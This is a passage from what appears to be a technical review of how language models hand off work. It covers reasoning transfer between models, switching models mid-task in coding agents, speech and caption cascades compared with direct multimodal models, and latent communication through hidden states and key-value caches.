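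*CoT-X* (2025) also found stronger transfer within model families when it compared DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that switches among GPT-5 models barely changed CoQA scores because the models share conventions. However, the scores of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 moved by at most 1.3 points even when another company's model had written the earlier replies.

In the table, Llama 8B unexpectedly scored lower after reading the first quarter of a solution by the much larger Llama (42.2%) than it did alone (47.8%). The interruption may have caused the drop, because models finishing a solution worked from a different prompt than models solving a problem alone. Lu and colleagues didn't have any model continue its own truncated solution, so their experiment can't show whether this is the cause.

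### What the second model takes from the text

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning of three stronger models into ten parts and gave four weaker models more and more of it. With the complete reasoning, the weaker models came within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on AIME, a mathematics competition, 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 points on logic puzzles. On its own, the weakest model scored 15.6% on AIME, while the stronger models scored between 70% and 84%.

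This is less impressive than it sounds, because complete reasoning usually states the answer. When the weaker models had to answer AIME questions immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the correct number had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before the number appeared. The researchers looked at 494 cases in which a weaker model had failed without help and succeeded before seeing the answer. In about half, the text had supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or division into cases, and in most of the others, intermediate results.

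A model can build on reasoning it could not have produced. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that, after reading as little as 20% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B could solve competition problems it had previously failed.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found much smaller benefits. They gave ten open models between 20% and 80% of a stronger model's reasoning on maths questions that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the questions that met this criterion for all ten models, no model solved more than 9.2%. On their own sets of hard questions, the models solved an average of 26.7%, but 18.6% of the supplied passages already contained the correct answer. Sometimes a model's continuation discarded that answer and reached a wrong one. Reasoning from the model that had trained them helped no more than reasoning from others.

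The two studies disagree at least partly because they used different questions. Li and Goyal kept only questions that a model almost always fails, while Cheng and colleagues also included in their averages questions that a model can answer or that are slightly too hard for it. Neither study had the stronger model finish its own truncated reasoning, a comparison needed to measure how much the weaker model failed to get from the text.

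Models can also be bad at abandoning a line of reasoning, whoever wrote it. Li and Goyal tested 15 models on maths questions each had always solved, interrupting each model with reasoning it had written about a different question. On average, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at maths, recovered 33.4% of the time, and the small Qwen3-1.7B 98.4%. Different weights can't explain these failures, because each model was given its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made two small models noticeably better at recovering.

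*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that one model's reasoning makes other models' answers more alike, which is useful only when the reasoning is right.

### Changing models during a coding task

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson et al., 2026) studies switching models partway through a task, which many coding tools allow. A user may start with a cheap model and, if it struggles, switch to a stronger one, or start with the strong model and let the cheap one finish. The study used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol.

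Ganz and colleagues use "handoff tax" to mean the poor combination of quality and cost when one model takes over another's work. That combination reflects the models' strengths, the first model's mistakes and the price of rereading. Anchan and Sen point out that their own "handoff tax" is different because it concerns notes between copies of one model.

The second model always started with the files as the first model had left them. It also received either the full record of the first model's work, a summary of it, or nothing else. The table averages results over seven switch points and includes only tasks that reached the switch, so each model's score when working alone differs with the direction of the switch.

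| Direction | Run | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong | Weak alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| | Strong alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| | Full record | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| | Summary by weak model | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| | Edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Strong to weak | Weak alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
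| | Strong alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| | Full record | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| | Summary by strong model | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
| | Edited files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

When the strong model took over with the full record, it recovered 47% of the gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the GPT models. For Claude, this was worse than discarding the weak model's attempt and having Opus start again, which would solve 79.2% and cost $0.90 in total, including the wasted work.

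The strong model had the entire record, so missing information can't be the cause. Removing the record raised scores by 3.1 points for Claude and 12.2 for GPT. Sol seems to have accepted much of Luna's work when it could see the record, which may explain the large GPT gain. It took about 7 steps with the record and about 15 with only the files, almost as many as it needs for a whole task. Telling Opus that a different model had written the record raised its score by only about one point.

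When the weak model continued the strong model's work, removing the record lowered the score by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT. The record therefore contained something useful to the weak model that the edited code did not. A summary did about as well as the full record, so the useful part could be stated briefly.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much is lost in the switch between models. If the starter's and finisher's contributions add up without loss, the shares of the gap recovered in the two directions should sum to 100%. With the full record, they sum to 97% for Claude and 115% for GPT, so they show no sign of extra loss. The estimate is rough because the two directions involve different tasks and switch points.

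The GPT models also switched late. On tasks of medium difficulty, Luna had taken at least 8 steps before Sol took over, and half of Luna's runs on these tasks end within 11 steps, so it is unsurprising that the starter mattered more than the finisher. Timing had a similar effect within the Claude pair. With the full record, later switches reduced the recovery from 57% to 39% when Haiku started and raised it from 35% to 61% when Opus started.

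*The Replay Gap* (2026) included a control in which coding agents kept the same model at the point where other runs switched models. None of these 359 continuations changed whether the agent solved the task. Switching models changed the outcome five times, across three tasks. Stronger models solved tasks the original model had failed, and a weaker model failed a task the original had solved. But the agents solved at most 3% of tasks to begin with, so the experiment could not have detected a modest loss.

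### Whether a cheap finisher saves money

The same reasoning about cost applies when a strong model plans and a cheap one executes, or when one model designs a change to a program and another edits the files. The handoffs from strong to weak models are similar, except that the strong model had already done some of the editing.

The simplest alternative at the same cost is to randomly assign each task to either the strong model or the weak one and have that model do all of it. For Claude, assigning just over a fifth of the tasks to Opus and the rest to the weak model would cost $0.51, the same as the handoff, and this split would solve about 59% of all tasks, while the handoff solved 65.6%. For GPT, assigning about 86% of the tasks to Sol would match the handoff's cost of $0.41, and the split would solve about 83% of all tasks, slightly more than the handoff's 81.0%.

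In general, a handoff beats random assignment if the share of the quality gap it recovers and the share of the savings it keeps add up to more than 100%. Ganz and colleagues report both shares for two more kinds of task. In one, the user reveals the requirements over several turns, and in the other, the model searches the web for hard-to-find facts. The second model always receives the full record.

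| Task and models | Direction | Gap recovered | Savings kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude | Strong to weak | 50% | 80% | 130% |
| Coding, GPT | Strong to weak | 79% | 14% | 93% |
| Gradual requirements, Claude | Strong to weak | 31% | 53% | 84% |
| Gradual requirements, Claude | Weak to strong | 86% | 36% | 122% |
| Web search, GPT | Strong to weak | 57% | 77% | 134% |
| Web search, GPT | Weak to strong | 96% | −30% | 66% |

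Starting with a strong model and finishing with a cheap one can therefore be worth the money, but not always. When requirements arrive gradually, no model can solve the task until the last one is known, so it is better to use the strong model at the end.

The saving is less clear when one model does all the reasoning and another only answers. *CoT-X* reports that when a 32-billion-parameter model reasons and a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters answers, the pair keeps much of the accuracy of using the large model for both. Answering then takes less compute, but the large model still has to produce the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues tried stopping the stronger model early, once four weaker models had agreed on an answer at two successive points. On AIME, when the weaker models could continue reasoning, this used 74% of the stronger model's reasoning and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The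 74% excludes everything the four weaker models generated.

Random assignment is also an easy baseline to beat. Luna could have attempted each task about eight times for the $0.41 that the GPT coding handoff cost. Ganz and colleagues didn't test repeated attempts, whose value would depend on having a reliable way to pick the best attempt.

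## Joining models with different skills through text

A speech recogniser can turn speech into text, and a text-only language model can answer questions about that text. Each supplies a skill the other lacks, so the pair is a better test of splitting capabilities between models than a strong and a weak reasoner that continue each other's work. Such pairs can be compared with a single model that takes in the sound or image directly.

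### What a transcript leaves out

In a speech *cascade*, a recogniser transcribes the audio, and a language model or translation system works from the transcript. Another component may then read the result aloud. A *direct* model takes the audio itself as input. Most recent direct models are speech LLMs, in which an encoder turns the recording into vectors and a small network called an adapter maps them into the language model's word embedding space.

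An ordinary transcript contains the words and little else. "You're leaving now" can be a question, an order or a complaint, depending on the tone. The transcript also may not show who spoke, which word they stressed or how long they hesitated. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) cites Bentivogli and colleagues (2021) on the loss of prosody (rhythm, intonation and emphasis). It adds that many languages have no written form, which makes a cascade impractical or impossible for them.

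The recogniser can also get the words wrong, and the next component has no recording to check them against. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) describes one such error in a German sentence about Mogadishu. The first component, which turned German speech into English text, wrote the city's name as "UgoDIShu". The speech synthesiser treated the odd capitals as word breaks, and its output was unintelligible. A direct model mostly copied the sound of the name, and people could understand it.

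A transcript can preserve more information by marking speakers and pauses, or by listing several guesses at an unclear word, but the next component must have learned to use these additions.

### Translation by cascades and direct models

The results of older comparisons between the two designs depended heavily on the amount of training data. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade whose parts had the same architecture as their counterparts in the direct model. The direct model performed better only when both had the full training data.

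Lam, Schamoni and Riezler (2020), in *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation*, also matched the architecture and the data, and their cascade scored up to 5.1 points higher on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. But they had adapted the cascade's parts to each other. They used the translator's performance to improve the recogniser, and trained the translator on several versions of each transcript so that it would tolerate misspellings.

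In *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022), the direct model outscored the cascade by an average of 3.9 BLEU points with the same training data. Part of that gap may come from how the cascade split the text, because it translated one block of captions at a time and a badly placed break could cut off words needed for the translation. *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024) found that the two designs performed nearly equally for most of the Indian languages tested.

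*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison for speech LLMs, covering 12 cascades, 6 speech LLMs and 4 older direct systems on 16 benchmarks. Cascades were the most reliable overall, and only two speech LLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, regularly matched the best of them. In a small human evaluation, a cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, Voxtral 80.4 and an older direct system 78.3. Although Voxtral had access to the sound, the raters marked 10 omissions in its translations and 6 in the cascade's.

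Most of these systems contain different language models, and those differences could hide an effect of the transcript. Papi and colleagues therefore also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades that paired its underlying language model, Qwen3, with each of four speech recognisers. The scores come from xCOMET, a model that rates translation quality up to 100.

| Benchmark and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
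|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

Qwen3-Omni beat the cascade that used Whisper as its recogniser on every test, by 1.9 points on average. Against the best cascade for each test, its average lead was only 0.5 points, and no single difference reached 2 points, the level at which human raters would agree about 90% of the time. This second comparison slightly favours the cascades, because the best one was picked after seeing the scores. The choice of recogniser could matter far more than whether the system used a transcript. On WMT, whose recordings contain background noise, replacing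 Whisper with Seamless lowered Qwen3's score from 65.0 to 35.8.

Other recent results also favour cascades or show small differences. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) used the same models in both designs. Whisper, for example, either translated the speech itself or transcribed it for a separate translation model. The cascades generally did better, although they had a second model to help. Cascades also did best in 2025 at IWSLT, a yearly evaluation of speech translation. This is one reason the system in *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) is also a cascade.

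Cascades have a clearer weakness when the output is also speech. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), two cascades scored 0.861 and 0.852 for the quality of the translated text, close to the leading direct model's 0.880, but their speech sounded less natural. A synthesiser that receives only text has to make up the intonation. The cascades' synthesisers may also be worse, and any loss from that would not be caused by passing text between models.

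A broken component can easily look like a bad interface. *Direct Translation between Sign Languages* (2026) compared a direct model with a cascade that went through written text. The direct model had a lower average error in reproducing the signer's movements, 2.25 against 2.44. But the cascade had produced the same transcript for 76 different clips of Chinese Sign Language. When those clips were excluded, the cascade had the lower error, 2.25 against the direct model's 2.45.

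### Speech models that behave like a cascade

A direct model gains little from hearing the sound if it uses only the words. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether current speech LLMs use only the words. The hypothesis is about tasks where replacing the recording with a transcript loses almost nothing the task needs, according to Ao and colleagues' loss formula, with the recording as the evidence and the transcript as the message. On these tasks, a speech LLM and a cascade with the same language model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

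To test this, Billa took three open speech LLMs and combined the language model in each with Whisper. Agreement was measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two systems agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8.

Ultravox, a speech LLM built on Llama 3.1 8B, behaved much like its cascade. The two had an agreement of 0.93 on sorting news stories by topic, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When both put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same category 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, both had got the words right, so the mistake came from the language model. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely, with an agreement of 0.54 on the positive-or-negative task.

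A cascade with Qwen2.5 scored 79.3% on the common-sense questions, while Ultravox scored 70.5%. When the cascade used the same language model as Ultravox, their scores did not differ significantly. The nine-point gap therefore seems to come mostly from the language models rather than the difference in design.

Tone of voice should help on two other tests, which involve identifying emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends* and sarcasm in television clips. The cascade with Qwen2.5, whose language model received only text, scored 51.8% on emotions, while the three open speech LLMs scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied with the cascade on emotions and beat it on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%. But no cascade used Gemini as its language model, so Gemini's lead may come from better reasoning about the words.

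The open models retained information about the sound. Simple probes could still read loudness from Ultravox's last layers and, less accurately, pitch. But the model made little use of this information. When Billa removed the directions that encode loudness and pitch, Ultravox's score on emotions fell only from 40.8% to 37.7%. Billa attributes this to training that doesn't reward attention to tone.

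Removing the directions that predict text brought accuracy close to zero on every task, which Billa takes as evidence that the models need an internal transcript. This evidence is less convincing than it looks, because a model that had only lost the words could still guess between positive and negative and be right half the time. A score near zero means the model stopped giving usable answers. The removal continued while the model was writing, so it may have damaged the model's ability to write as well as its understanding of the speech.

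Billa's results on noise differ from those of Papi and colleagues. With background voices as loud as the speaker, Billa's main cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Papi and colleagues found that nearly all speech LLMs coped with noise at least as well as cascades, whose recognisers often produced words nobody had said, which the language model then translated. The difference may come from the tasks, since a few correct words are often enough to classify a sentence, but translating it requires nearly all of them. In Billa's tests, replacing the large Whisper model with a small one barely changed the cascade's answers.

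Papi and colleagues also found that cascades were generally more stable on emotional speech. However, they scored the written translations, so systems got little credit for tone that the words don't show.

### Captions as an interface

With images, a vision model writes a caption in place of a transcript, and a language model answers from the caption. Zeng and colleagues used text this way in Socratic Models (2022) to connect models trained on different kinds of data through their prompts. With early vision models, a description could work better than the image itself. *BLUEX Revisited* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 often did better on Brazilian university entrance exams when it read descriptions of the pictures than when it saw them.

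*CaptionQA* (2025) tests what a caption leaves out by having the same model answer questions from an image and from its own caption of that image. Accuracy fell by roughly 9% with the caption, but the loss varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the image and 17.2 points apart when they answered from captions. LLaVA therefore lost about 16 points more than Claude, either because its captions were poorer or because it used them less well. A fixed limit on what text can express would not produce this difference.

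Scores also depended on the type of picture. Models usually scored 77–96% from captions of products in online shops and 66–87% from captions of scenes a robot might act in. A caption can easily give a jacket's colour and brand, but few people would think to mention whether a gripper fits between a cup and the wall, which a robot may need to know. The questions about robots may also be harder even for a model that sees the image.

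A caption works well when the question is predictable and the answer is short, as with the text on a sign, the number of people in a room or the values in a small chart. If the question is hard to predict, the developer can give it to the vision model before the model writes the caption. Similarly, Chu and Shen's agents did better when one of them sent the error code first.

Other questions remain difficult even then, because answering them requires comparing many small details that are hard to list. Examples include whether two photographs show the same person and whether the edge of a shadow on an X-ray is irregular. If the vision model has the skill to make the comparison itself, it can pass on its conclusion, but the language model can't check that conclusion.

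Text-only models do surprisingly well with captions on tests that mainly require reasoning. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model with 8 billion parameters correctly answered over 75% of a set of visual reasoning questions from captions by large vision models. The score still depends on the quality of the caption. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter reasoner scored 65.1% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, using MetaCaptioner's captions, and 56.0% using a different captioner's.

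In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025), the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.1% when it described the image and then reasoned from the description, which was higher than when it was given the image and the question together. The model had been specially trained to write captions, which favours the first approach. Even so, the result fits Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information, since the caption may put visual information into a form the model can reason about more easily.

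### Two language models joined by cross-attention

In *LLM Augmented LLMs*, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024) joined two language models with different knowledge without passing text between them. A large general model, the anchor, draws on a small specialist. Training changes only a connector between the two models and leaves their own weights fixed.

Both models read the same input. At every fourth layer of the specialist, the connector converts its hidden states to the size the anchor uses. It then applies *cross-attention*, which works like the attention inside a model except that the two sides come from different models. The anchor's hidden state supplies a query, and the specialist's converted states supply the keys and values. The anchor can thus take most from those states of the specialist that are most relevant to what it is computing. The connector adds the result to the anchor's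 own hidden state:

new *H*(anchor) = *H*(anchor) + cross-attention(converted *H*(specialist), *H*(anchor))

The anchor's remaining layers continue from there and produce the next token. Both models then read that token, and the process repeats.

In one experiment, the specialist had memorised 25,000 made-up keys, each standing for a number, and the anchor could do arithmetic. The task was to solve expressions written with keys, such as K1 + K2 − K3. Alone, the specialist solved 0.7% of them and the anchor solved none. The two models solved 84.3% when joined by a connector whose training examples covered only a fifth of the keys.

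Bansal and colleagues didn't test a version in which the models exchange text, because they thought such systems need too much prompt engineering. In their tests, the specialist correctly replaced the keys with numbers in 98.1% of expressions, and the anchor solved 73.7% of expressions written in numbers. If these errors are independent, a pipeline that passed the rewritten expression as text would solve about 72%.

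That is 12 points less than the joined models achieved, but the text can't have lost any information the anchor needed, because "10 + 22 − 24" contains the whole problem. The connector's training more likely explains the gap, since the estimated pipeline had none. A fair comparison would also train the anchor on the specialist's messages. Other researchers pass vectors between general language models with little or no extra training, as in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025).

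### Separating the interface from joint training

Unlike an ordinary cascade, a direct model has parts that exchange vectors and have usually been trained together. Either difference could explain a gap in accuracy, so the table sorts the systems by both.

| | Skills trained separately | Skills trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Text between the parts | Ordinary cascade or caption pipeline | Lam and colleagues' cascade, or one model that answers from its own caption |
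| Vectors between the parts | Bansal and colleagues' joined models | Direct speech or vision model |

Most studies compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. If the direct model does better, the transcript may have lost information, or the language model may have improved at its task by learning from speech as well as text. Qwen3-Omni's small lead could have either cause, because its developers trained the language model further to handle speech, so its weights differ from those of the Qwen3 in the cascades.

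To isolate the effect of the text interface, a researcher has to keep the weights the same. *CaptionQA* does this and finds a loss of roughly 9%, while the experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a gain. For speech, *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs* (2025) compared versions of one speech LLM that translated either directly or after writing a transcript. Writing the transcript first scored about 5 BLEU points higher. Direct translation kept improving as more speech paired with machine translations was added to the training data, and it nearly caught up for translation from Catalan.

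*Listening or Reading?* (2025) describes this kind of setup as one where the recording stays in the context while the model translates, so the transcript can help without removing any sound. The transcript's advantage depended on how much the model had been trained to translate directly from the recording, so even a comparison within one model reflects its training.

The two designs rarely have equal training data. A cascade can learn recognition from transcribed speech and translation from written text, both of which are more plentiful than speech paired with translations. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) removes this difference by further training every part of its cascade on the direct model's data. This makes the test of the architecture fairer but takes away an advantage the cascade would have in practice.

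The systems also differ in size and speed. The best ones in Papi and colleagues' comparison were also the largest of their kind, and Voxtral ran up to 33 times faster than some systems of similar quality. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore not choose the highest-scoring system.

Bansal and colleagues also trained the anchor further on the specialist's data, which puts both skills into one set of weights. Their experiments therefore give some idea of what joint training adds. The translation and code explanation scores measure overlap with a reference text, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

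| Task | Anchor alone | Joined to the specialist | Anchor trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from ten languages, mostly low-resource | 41.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| Maths problems in ten low-resource languages | 22.5 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 16.4 | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Writing code from a description (MBPP) | 28.6 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| Explaining code, average of six programming languages | 32.3 | 32.8 | 29.0 |

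The single model scored 10.8 points higher at writing code from a description. Neither system has a text boundary, so text can't be the cause. The single model was worse at explaining code and gained nothing on the maths problems, because the new training had overwritten some of the anchor's existing knowledge. It scored 27.1% on maths in high-resource languages, compared with 33.1% for the joined models.

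The models date from 2023 and score far below current ones. The single model was trained on all of the specialist's data, while the connector was trained on only 5–7% of it. The last column may understate what one set of weights can do, because further training is only one way to combine skills, and mixing the anchor's original data with the new data might have reduced forgetting.

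## Sending internal states instead of text

If text is a bottleneck, models should do better when they exchange internal states. Bansal and colleagues joined two models this way through cross-attention but didn't compare the result with an exchange of text. Other researchers have made that comparison, using messages that range from blends of word embeddings to whole key-value caches, and most report higher accuracy than with text. But in two of these systems, the receiver did about as well with a message about a different question as with one about the question it was answering.

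### Blended embeddings and hidden states

The smallest change is to stop the sender from committing to one word at a time. In *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), the models in a debate skip the random draw. At each position, the message contains an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by the probability the sender gives each word. If one word has 55%, another 40% and a third 5%, the vector is

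0.55*e*₁ + 0.40*e*₂ + 0.05*e*₃

where each *e* is a word's embedding. The receiver therefore gets some indication of the rival word, which ordinary text drops.

This also works between two models that share a vocabulary but have different embeddings, such as LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B. The software averages the receiver's embeddings, weighted by the sender's probabilities. Without any training, the method scored 0.5% to 3.5% higher on GSM8K than debate in ordinary language, depending on the model.

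A sender can also pass on a hidden state from one of its intermediate layers. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li pause the receiver at a middle layer, combine its hidden state with one from the sender, and run the remaining layers on the result. This method adds no parameters and needs no training. On coordination games and reasoning benchmarks, it scored up to 27.0% higher than communication in natural language, with less than a quarter of the computation.

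In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du and colleagues send a whole series of last-layer hidden states. These go into the receiver's input between two markers, where word embeddings would normally be. A model's first layer has never received last-layer states as input, so a small trained adapter rescales them and makes them easier for the receiver to interpret.

### Copies that share a cache

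*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a training-free system in which copies of one model pass on their key-value caches. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes text. The planner reads the question and its instructions, then takes up to 80 latent steps, in which it uses its last hidden state as its next input instead of choosing a word. The software places the planner's cache from every layer in front of the critic's own, so the critic can attend to everything the planner read and computed.

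To turn a last-layer state *h* into an input *e*, the software multiplies it by a fixed matrix:

*e* = *hW*ₐ

The method calculates the matrix *W*ₐ once from the model's own weights. *W*ₐ maps each word's unembedding vector as closely as possible to the same word's input embedding. This step raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tests.

On average, the four agents scored 14.6% higher than a single answer from one model and 2.8% higher than the same agents exchanging text. These seem to be relative changes, since the average lead over text in the published Qwen3 scores is about 1.5 percentage points. The gain in speed over text is clearer. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast because the first three agents wrote no text. But it usually took longer than a single answer, and Zou and colleagues didn't compare it with a vote among several answers.

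Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that an agent's output is the same whether it receives its predecessor's cache or processes its predecessor's output directly. For ordinary tokens, a copy of the model could rebuild the same cache from the text, so the transfer only saves it from rereading the text. Any content that text lacks must therefore come from the latent steps, which never become words. They estimate that latent steps can be 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B, but this figure reflects how much a vector can hold, not how much useful content it has.

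### Why different models need a translator

Copies of a model can use each other's caches because their queries and keys represent properties in the same way. For each new token, a model computes a query and compares it with every stored key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Suppose a model's query for the subject of a sentence is (1, 0) and its key for a subject is also (1, 0). The result is 1, a match. A separately trained model might use (0, 1) as its key for a subject. If it sent its cache to the first model, the result would be 0, and the first model would miss the subject even though the key identifies it.

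A translator also has to handle any differences in how many layers the models have, how long their keys are, how they split text into tokens and how they encode positions.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, first tested whether the cache for a text can hold information that the text itself lacks. They had a model read worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model scored 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% when the examples stayed in the cache. The cached states for the question had therefore kept about four fifths of the examples' benefit.

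Their method, C2C, has both models read the same question. A trained network, the fuser, combines the two caches at each layer *n* of the receiver:

new cache = *C*ₙ + *F*ₙ(*C*ₙ, *S*ₙ)

*C*ₙ is the receiver's cache, *S*ₙ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and *F*ₙ is the correction the fuser computes. A gate switches the correction on or off for each layer. Training changes only the fuser, which learns from 500,000 general examples to make the receiver's answers match reference answers.

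Qwen3-0.6B averaged 48.0% on four multiple-choice tests when it received internal states from Qwen2.5-0.5B through C2C. It averaged 42.6% when Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote it an analysis of the question instead, and 37.0% alone. With three senders tested, C2C's average lead over text ranged from 3.1 to 5.4 points. C2C was also faster than text because the sender didn't have to write anything.

Two other results suggest that the sender contributed little. When the receiver served as its own sender, it still averaged 46.4%, keeping 86% of the gain. Among five pairs of models tested on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the best pair scored 46.9%. Its sender was a small coding model that scored 25.1% by itself, about the same as guessing among four options.

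C2C adds to a cache that the receiver has already built from the question. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted the converted cache to work even if the receiver is never given the question. Their adapter removes the sender's position encoding from the keys, converts each group of keys and values with a separate small network, and adds the receiver's position encoding. They first train the adapter to reproduce the cache the receiver would compute from the same text, then train it on mathematics and science questions, giving the receiver the question only some of the time.

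When the receiver could see the question, the adapter beat text by 6.0 to 22.4 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, across six pairs of Qwen3 models. It also beat text in every comparison on the two other tests related to its training questions. On tests it had not trained for, the adapter always won on OpenBookQA, a science test, but text led on MMLU-Redux and in five of six comparisons on medical exam questions.

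When only the sender could see the question, the receiver solved 82% to 91% of GSM8K problems from the converted cache and 19% to 57% from text. This is weak evidence against text, because a sender can copy a short maths problem into its message. In one pair, the receiver solved 89.4% when it had both the question and the sender's text.

### Swapping in another question's message

When a latent channel raises accuracy, the receiver may be using the message, or training may have improved the receiver independently of the sender. To separate these explanations, *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares the receiver's accuracy when it gets the correct message, a message made for a different question, or no message.

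system gain = accuracy with the correct message − accuracy with no message

pairing gain = accuracy with the correct message − accuracy with another question's message

If a receiver scores 40% alone, 55% with the sender's message about the same question, and 54% with a message about a different question, the system gain is 15 points and the pairing gain is 1 point. The system is useful, but only one of the 15 points comes from the sender's work on that question. Bertalanič and Fortuna used a similar control when they gave debaters reasoning about unrelated problems.

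Wu and colleagues shuffled the messages within each benchmark so that no question kept its own, and left everything else unchanged.

| System and test | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|
| C2C, MMLU-Redux | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| C2C, OpenBookQA | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| C2C, ARC-Challenge | 15.44 | 0.42 |
| LatentMAS, ARC-Challenge | 4.86 | 0.60 |

ARC-Challenge is another science test. In a fifth comparison, LatentMAS on 200 GSM8K questions, the pairing gain was also at most 0.60 points, or about one question.

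This means these gains did not come mainly from what the sender had worked out about each question. In C2C, the fuser also takes the receiver's own cache as input, and with 478 million parameters it is nearly as large as the receiver, so it can learn to improve that cache whatever the sender provides. LatentMAS has no trained part, so the reason for its gain is less clear. Putting any extra states before the solver's context may change how the solver answers.

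A message made for another question in the same benchmark can still contain general information, such as that the task is a science question with four options. The states analyzed in *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* contained this kind of information. Swapping messages between questions leaves it largely intact, so the control doesn't show that the messages were empty.

The exact figures are uncertain. Wu and colleagues measured a score of 30.6% for C2C's receiver alone on MMLU-Redux, while Fu and colleagues measured 35.5%. With the higher baseline, the system gain would be 7.4 points instead of 12.3. When Wu and colleagues trained C2C fusers themselves, 13 of the 20 confidence intervals for the pairing gain included zero, and the largest pairing gain was 2.8 points (interval 0.6 to 5.2). So some question-specific information may get through, but it explains little of the improvement.

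Using a better sender didn't help the receiver much either. Replacing a C2C sender of 0.6 billion parameters with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters, raised the sender's accuracy by 29.9 points but the receiver's by only 3.5.

### Sending the states behind a draft answer

C2C sends the sender's cache for the question alone, before the sender has worked on an answer. The receiver has read the same question, so it may have little to gain. Draft-KV sends states from the sender's attempt at an answer instead:

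1. The sender reads the question and writes a draft answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. The software runs the sender once more over the question and the draft, and saves the keys and values at four layers. The receiver will see only those at the draft's positions.
3. At each of the four layers, one matrix converts the keys and another converts the values to the receiver's format.
4. The receiver reads the question as usual. At four of its own layers, it also attends to the converted states and adds the result to its hidden state.
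5. Gates control how strongly the message affects the receiver. They start at zero, so the message has no effect before training.

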